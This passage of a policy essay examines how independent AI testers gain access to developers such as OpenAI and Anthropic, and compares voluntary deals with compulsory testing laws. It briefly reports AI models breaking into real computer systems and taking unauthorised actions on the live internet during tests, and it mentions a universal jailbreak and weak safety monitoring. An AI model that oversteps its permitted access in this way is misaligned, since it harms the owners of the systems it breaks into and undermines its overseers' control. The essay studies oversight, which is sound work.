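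Tighter rules apply to conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the system's logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no access to the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company control over the kind of evidence most likely to reveal a gap between its written procedures and its actual practice.

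OpenAI also pre-approves the employees Apollo may speak to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint who knew this would presumably hesitate to approach Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

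Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. For six weeks from early December, staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the internal tests that OpenAI runs for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for further access. It must also approve each staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

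Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the text in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything learned on site. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If the worst behaviour it finds is in a model that OpenAI never releases, the public report won't include it.

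The agreement provides some protection. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it can also disclose whether redactions made a meaningful difference. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to that committee, and can approach the committee directly if this fails. OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad result from the committee. But the committee's members are responsible for overseeing OpenAI, so informing them is not a substitute for informing the public.

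OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest training run so far using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. According to the passage of the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own experiments, but only within the selected run and the agreed access and resources. A problem in a smaller run would therefore fall outside the assessment. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

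Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for a tester to have a client that might buy it. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count as outside scrutiny.

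Short terms give OpenAI much of the power that a right of termination would. When a tester's access runs out after six weeks or four months, OpenAI can offer less next time, so it doesn't need to expel the tester. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of testers and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to grant access. Because the arrangement was voluntary, nobody could hold the company to Altman's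 promise when the terms turned out to be narrower.

### METR inside Anthropic

The access Anthropic announced in October 2026 is closer to what Altman had promised. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

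Anthropic has given up the right to veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Fixing the categories in advance helps because Anthropic doesn't yet know which findings will embarrass it. It also makes disputes easier to settle, because they are about whether a passage fits a category rather than about Anthropic's motives.

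METR had worked under looser limits on redaction earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November about an August report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR states that the published review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. These terms relied on METR to be candid about what was redacted, while the October terms also limit how much can be redacted.

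Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily access well, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

### Agreements with governments

Much less is public about the deals with government testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement described the purpose of the agreements but did not include their text. Coverage of CAISI's newer deals, up to May 2026, reported who had signed and what access they would give, but not who could edit the findings.

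The British government published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They aren't legally binding, and they describe cooperation with UK AISI in general terms. They don't specify whether a developer sees a draft report, how long it has to respond, or what happens if the two sides disagree.

CBS News found that the White House's August framework for testing models' hacking abilities was still unpublished in September. Without the text, outsiders can't judge how well it protects testers. It might let a government centre publish results over a company's objection, or it might treat every result as the company's confidential information.

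Governments have a stronger case for secrecy than companies do, because some of the tests concern weapons and use classified information. That is a reason to withhold results and methods, but not obviously a clause about who may review a report. Transluce was able to publish such a clause for a six-week pilot.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions concern independence, a variety of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. The table compares what developers can keep out of a report under each set of terms.

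| Terms | What the developer can keep out | What the tester can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Anything OpenAI does not approve | Contract terms are confidential |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions justified |
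| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, and staff statements without attestation or independent proof | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Only what protects intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, through a time-limited process | Methods, findings, access and the broader terms |

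METR's October terms at Anthropic come closest to the minimum on both redaction and access. The November agreements at OpenAI clearly improve on the 2025 excerpts, mainly because testers can now describe the limits they worked under. But letting a developer redact any non-public information goes much further than the forum would allow, and the forum's list includes nothing equivalent to a ban on results about internal-only models.

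The forum also wants evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with the developer. Transluce refuses payment, which helps it meet these conditions. Accenture, which Anthropic has also chosen as an embedded evaluator, is a more doubtful case. It makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

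OpenAI has partly met the forum's condition on variety by choosing four organisations (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). The forum also wants evaluators to be free to explain how their conclusions differ, but the four have mostly separate assignments. If Transluce judges OpenAI's internal tests favourably, none of the others is assigned to check that judgement.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement with OpenAI that falls well short of the letter's minimum conditions on access and redaction. Accepting it was probably sensible, since a tester can learn more from six weeks of limited access than from none. The agreement also shows how weak the testers' bargaining position is, because OpenAI could recruit a well-respected organisation on these terms.

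Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to write into a voluntary deal. The forum mentions lawsuits and the loss of funding, but a developer can also decline to invite a tester back. Transluce receives no fee from OpenAI, but its pilot will end in mid-January, so it may well be finishing its report while it negotiates the larger assessment planned for early 2027.

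## What AI testers have published under voluntary access

If testers soften their findings to protect their access, their reports should get milder as the access becomes more valuable. METR's work on Anthropic is the best place to check this. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed the company's safety claims at least five times, and it had far more access at the end than at the start.

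### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts of Anthropic's argument, including unredacted ones.

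METR's reviews became harsher in 2026. In March, METR (2026) disputed the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and of its assessment of the model's alignment (whether its aims are the ones Anthropic intended). In the full review, METR (2026) lists the evidence it used, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had based the claim partly on a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating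 it completely. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on this evidence alone. It still accepted the claim because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

METR posted two versions of the May review and recommended that readers use the first. The first reviewed the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's revisions. If METR had posted only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its report in response to the criticism, and later readers would have found a better report and a less critical review.

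On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in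 response to its comments.

Two weeks later METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related disagreement. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR revealed that Anthropic's public wording was milder than its private wording. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

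This makes it unlikely that METR feared losing its access. It criticised Anthropic in March and May, and by August its staff were working inside the company. They stayed until 29 October, nine days after the harshest of the reviews appeared.

Part of the pattern has other explanations. Anthropic's models grew more capable over the year, so there was probably more to criticise, and a tester worried about losing access could have become more critical while still holding back. Anthropic also had good reasons to keep METR. In September it had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment. By mid-October it had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, as it noted when it announced METR's new access. Expelling the best-known evaluator a few days later would have been very embarrassing, but a less famous tester couldn't count on the same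 protection.

METR also criticised Anthropic's methods much more than its conclusions. It agreed that the risk was low in October 2025, and again in May, October and November 2026. A developer can accept criticism of its survey design far more easily than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. But METR agreed because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, and a company would much rather hear that its safeguards work. METR probably did think the risk was low. The harder test will come when a tester thinks the risk is high and the developer wants to continue.

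### Findings before and after release

All five METR reviews covered models already in use, so none could delay a launch. A finding before release can cost the developer much more.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. After six hours of expert work, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards in general rather than for one particular request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking, but UK AISI was unable to test that version properly.

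The harsh finding became public with OpenAI named, which is evidence against the idea that testers soften their findings under voluntary access. But the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI released the model without waiting for the institute to check the fix, and it had no obligation to wait.

Some tests before release are much more limited. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed all of this and called the assessment preliminary. A reader who saw only that METR had evaluated the model before release might assume the evaluation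 was much more thorough.

UK AISI has also published an unwelcome finding that involved its own conduct. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and had traced the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress calling such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position the company later backed away from. Misconfiguration could not explain the British case, because UK AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two faults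 in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Outside scrutiny can also reveal problems before the tester writes anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the models had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This benefit depends on the company having to prepare material for an outsider, so compulsory testing could produce it too.

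The table covers seven reports on two developers.

| Report | Developer named | Disagreement with the developer | Limits on access or evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, sabotage risk | Anthropic | None on the conclusion | Lists non-public material received | After release |
| METR, October 2025, tests of gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | One of six urgent recommendations not fully met | Discloses scope limits and one edit | After release |
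| METR, March 2026, sabotage risk | Anthropic | Disputes the strength of the reasoning | Five passages missing from the public report | After release |
| UK AISI, April 2026, as told by Transformer | OpenAI | Universal jailbreak found; OpenAI says it is fixed | Final safeguards not verified | Tested before release |
| METR, May 2026, automated R&D | Anthropic | Evidence inadequate, one survey answer miscounted | Appendix on the review process | After release |
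| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic | Report "far from adequate" | Based only on Anthropic's internal report | After release |
| METR, November 2026, automated R&D | Anthropic | Warning threshold may have been crossed | Describes all important redactions | After release |

Six of the seven reports contain a real disagreement with the developer, and all seven name the developer. But METR wrote six of the seven, and five concern Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how other testers treat other companies. Apollo Research has yet to publish its two reports from inside OpenAI, and CAISSI has stopped publishing.

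There is no documented case of a developer cutting or refusing access because of criticism in any of these seven reports. METR had criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both later let its staff in. The gap in UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 is a limit on access, but nothing suggests that OpenAI imposed it as a punishment.

### How far readers can rely on METR

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on its deepest access so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

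METR told readers about the redactions at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so this wasn't softening on its part. But in its spring report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. More of the evidence becomes commercially valuable as testers move from studying what a model can do to studying how quickly a company is improving its models.

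Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions still left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

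Who METR is matters more when readers can see less of the evidence. Scripps News called it "an independent monitoring group" in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not.

Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. It also reports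 that an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former company staff are well suited to the work.

People who have built frontier models know where to look for problems, but they may also find it hard to think badly of their friends. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence against the simple charge that friendship gets a company a clean report. It is weaker evidence against a subtler bias, such as giving a former colleague the benefit of the doubt in an interview that no outsider will read.

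Gyges's argument about money is less convincing. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. For the November assessment it used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Tokens are worth money, but METR would have little use for them if it weren't studying AI. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grant-maker intended the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

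The objection about size is much stronger. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Even a fearless team of that size would miss a great deal.

Gyges's last objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". The contract does allow this, and it is the only weakness Gyges lists that compulsory access would directly fix.

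### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sinkewicz (2026) relayed on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

While the Journal's sources drew attention to who received the information, OpenAI stressed how the researchers had handled it. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a company spokesperson said that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, breaking the company's policies and "the trust essential to our work".

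The two accounts are compatible, and how worrying the dismissals are depends on what the three employees shared. A company can reasonably dismiss someone for giving away trade secrets, even to a well-meaning recipient. The dismissals would be much more troubling if the three had revealed a danger that OpenAI was hiding from its testers. Either way, other employees have learned that they can be fired for an informal conversation with a safety organisation, and some will be more careful about what they say to such groups.

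OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced six weeks later, channels such conversations through staff the company has approved in advance. Employees can therefore talk to a tester safely, but only with OpenAI's knowledge. A law guaranteeing testers access to a company's models and records would not solve this problem unless it also protected the people who talked to testers.

### CAISSI stops publishing

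The US government's own testing centre has gone quiet, and the available evidence points more to politicians than to developers.

By May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 assessments. Its leadership was already unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job over his ties to Anthropic. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department changed its mind about him in April, while he was still going through the hiring formalities. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

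Sometime that summer, the centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reported that the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally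 to a White House office.

Some people think closer ties could help. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use both, as its allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a test shows that a model can attack power stations, a director who can reach the president's advisers the same day may do more good than a careful report published a month later.

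The documented interventions came from officials, including the one that led to Burns losing his job. The sequence of events doesn't show a developer asking the centre to mute its findings, and OpenAI had publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Critics who fear that the centre will mute its findings for the industry's sake may still be right. A company might like a government test whose results stay secret, since it can mention the test without anyone reading the outcome, but that is speculation.

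If Congress required developers to submit their models to CAISI, none of them could threaten to withhold the next one, but the president's staff could still choose the director and leave the reports unpublished. Protecting against that would require other provisions, such as a fixed term for the director or a legal deadline for publishing results. UK AISI published its unflattering findings about OpenAI and Anthropic without any power to compel access, so a government tester can be candid under voluntary deals if its own government lets it.

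### The findings nobody sees

CAISSI used to publish, so its silence is easy to notice. But a tester that drops a single finding usually leaves no trace, which makes the published record a poor guide to how often testers soften their reports.

One tester could make 14 findings, 4 of them harsh, and publish them all. Another could make 20, 10 of them harsh, and leave out 6 of the harsh ones. Both would have published 14 findings, 4 of them harsh, so nobody could tell from their websites which one had suppressed most of its harsh findings.

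METR's reviews therefore prove that a tester under a voluntary deal can repeatedly publish harsh findings about a company it depends on. They can't show what share of METR's harsh findings reached the public, and they are even weaker evidence about smaller testers, who may have more to lose and may attract less attention if they lose access.

If testers announced each assessment in a public register when it began, as medical researchers register trials, outsiders could count the reports that never appeared. The figure of more than 40 assessments at CAISSI gives them a starting point. A register wouldn't show whether a published report had been softened. To find that out, investigators would have to compare drafts with final versions or interview testers in confidence, as investigators did with International Monetary Fund staff when they looked into self-censorship there. Confidentiality would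 matter, since the two former officials who described CAISSI's new reporting line would speak only anonymously, fearing repercussions for the people who still work there.

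## What compulsory AI testing laws require so far

Only a law can guarantee that a tester keeps its access regardless of what it publishes, and few such laws exist. The table compares the rules on access, choice of tester, payment, publication and the power to delay a release in laws from the European Union, China, Illinois and California, and in a bill in Congress.

| Law | Duty of access | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Publication | Power to delay or stop a release |
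|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, when the Commission demands it | The Commission | The Commission | No general duty to publish results | No approval before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| China's interim measures | Yes, before a public launch | The provider, then the regulator | The provider, for its own assessment | A list of registered services, without test results | Yes |
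| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, to materials for an annual audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted report | No |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants a tester | The developer may | No duty to publish findings | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for a report at least every six months | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the government gets the full one | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

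There is almost no evidence of how these laws work in practice. The EU's powers are four months old, and audits under the Illinois law won't start before 2028. China has several years of practice, but its regulators publish too little for outsiders to judge how candid the testers are. So nobody can yet say whether testers with guaranteed access publish harsher findings than METR or UK AISI do without it, or whether developers who must buy an audit look for a lenient auditor. For now, the comparison with voluntary deals has to rest mostly on what the laws' texts allow.

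### The EU's new powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

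A developer that refuses testing under the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. Ignoring a request for information can bring a fine on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a developer can't replace a critical tester with a friendlier one, and the tester doesn't depend on the developer for money.

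On paper, this is the strongest protection against the access threat in any of the five laws. The Act is much weaker on publication. It obliges officials to protect confidential information and creates no general duty to publish evaluation findings, so the AI Office could report candidly to the Commission without the public learning anything. The Office is also part of the Commission, which leaves it open to the kind of political pressure that may have silenced CAISSI.

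The Commission describes the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of them after August and keep its formal powers in reserve. These dialogues look a lot like the deals that Segerson and Miceli modelled, except that the AI Office already has the power it would threaten to use.

The AI Office has used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins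 by the companies' models. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient.

The power to demand better documents is a small but real advantage of compulsion. A tester under a voluntary deal that finds a developer's documents inadequate can complain in its report, as METR did, but it can't make the developer produce better ones. The advantage may not survive a legal challenge, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first test of the rules. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI could expect EU investigations. By then, the Commission had not announced a compulsory model evaluation or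 a fine under the new powers.

### China's tests before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under the interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The measures don't cover research systems or internal tools that the public can't use.

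In China, the company first tests the model itself or hires someone to do it. Under technical requirements from 2024, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and its provincial branches then run their own checks. The regulator publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them, but not their scores.

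China's system shows that a government can make developers submit to testing before a launch. A developer there can't shut out a critical tester, and a bad result can keep a product off the market. But the tests focus heavily on what a chatbot may tell the public, including political content that the government prohibits. An official who enforces those rules strictly may be free of the industry's influence and still have no independence from the state. The system is poor evidence of whether testers there would report a danger that the government preferred to keep quiet.

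### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. California and New York do not require them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

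The auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test any models. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, which must describe, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it secures the model's weights. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons but skips one, the auditor should report that. But the auditor can report full compliance if the developer promises only a weak test and runs it every time.

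Developers must be audited, but they choose and pay their auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. The Act sets no minimum term for an auditor and doesn't require developers to rotate auditors, so the developer decides whether to keep one on.

The Act only partly secures auditors' access. They have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models. To protect secrets and security, the developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. If the two sides disagree over what is reasonably necessary, nobody has the job of settling the dispute. The state's attorney general could sue, but the auditor would probably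 have to report its own client first.

The Act also protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside auditors, so an employee in the position of the three people OpenAI dismissed would be safer going to the attorney general than to the auditor, unless another law protected the conversation. The EU has tried to address a similar problem by opening a confidential channel to the AI Office for people who work with AI developers, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

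The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove anything necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions. The state also gets the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more of the evidence than a journalist does. METR's October contract with Anthropic gave METR stronger publication rights than this statute gives an auditor, because METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

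A bad audit doesn't delay a release. A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, with revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Embarrassment may well be the more effective punishment, but how embarrassing an audit is depends on what the developer leaves in the published report.

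### California's optional testers

California took a different route with SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law tells a state agency to decide by January 2028 how private bodies can become independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, also calls the scheme voluntary. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

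Developers have a reason to use an IVO because a court may consider the fact that an audit took place if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, although this doesn't decide the case. They have even more reason to want a favorable audit. The state can suspend or remove an IVO that has conflicts of interest or misstates facts in its reports, which should put some limit on how far IVOs can favor developers. But the law doesn't require developers to give an IVO any access they would rather refuse.

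*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme in Connecticut, where the state can pick up to five IVOs for a pilot and companies that pass can use the result in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

California's older law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation. SB 813 may help by giving good testers a recognised status, but under both laws the developer decides whether an outsider can examine a model.

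### The federal bill

As of December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to test a frontier model or to report on its safety. President Trump revoked the Biden order that imposed one. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American proposals for independent verification up to October and found that no federal proposal had become law.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was sent to two House committees on 23 July and has not advanced since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

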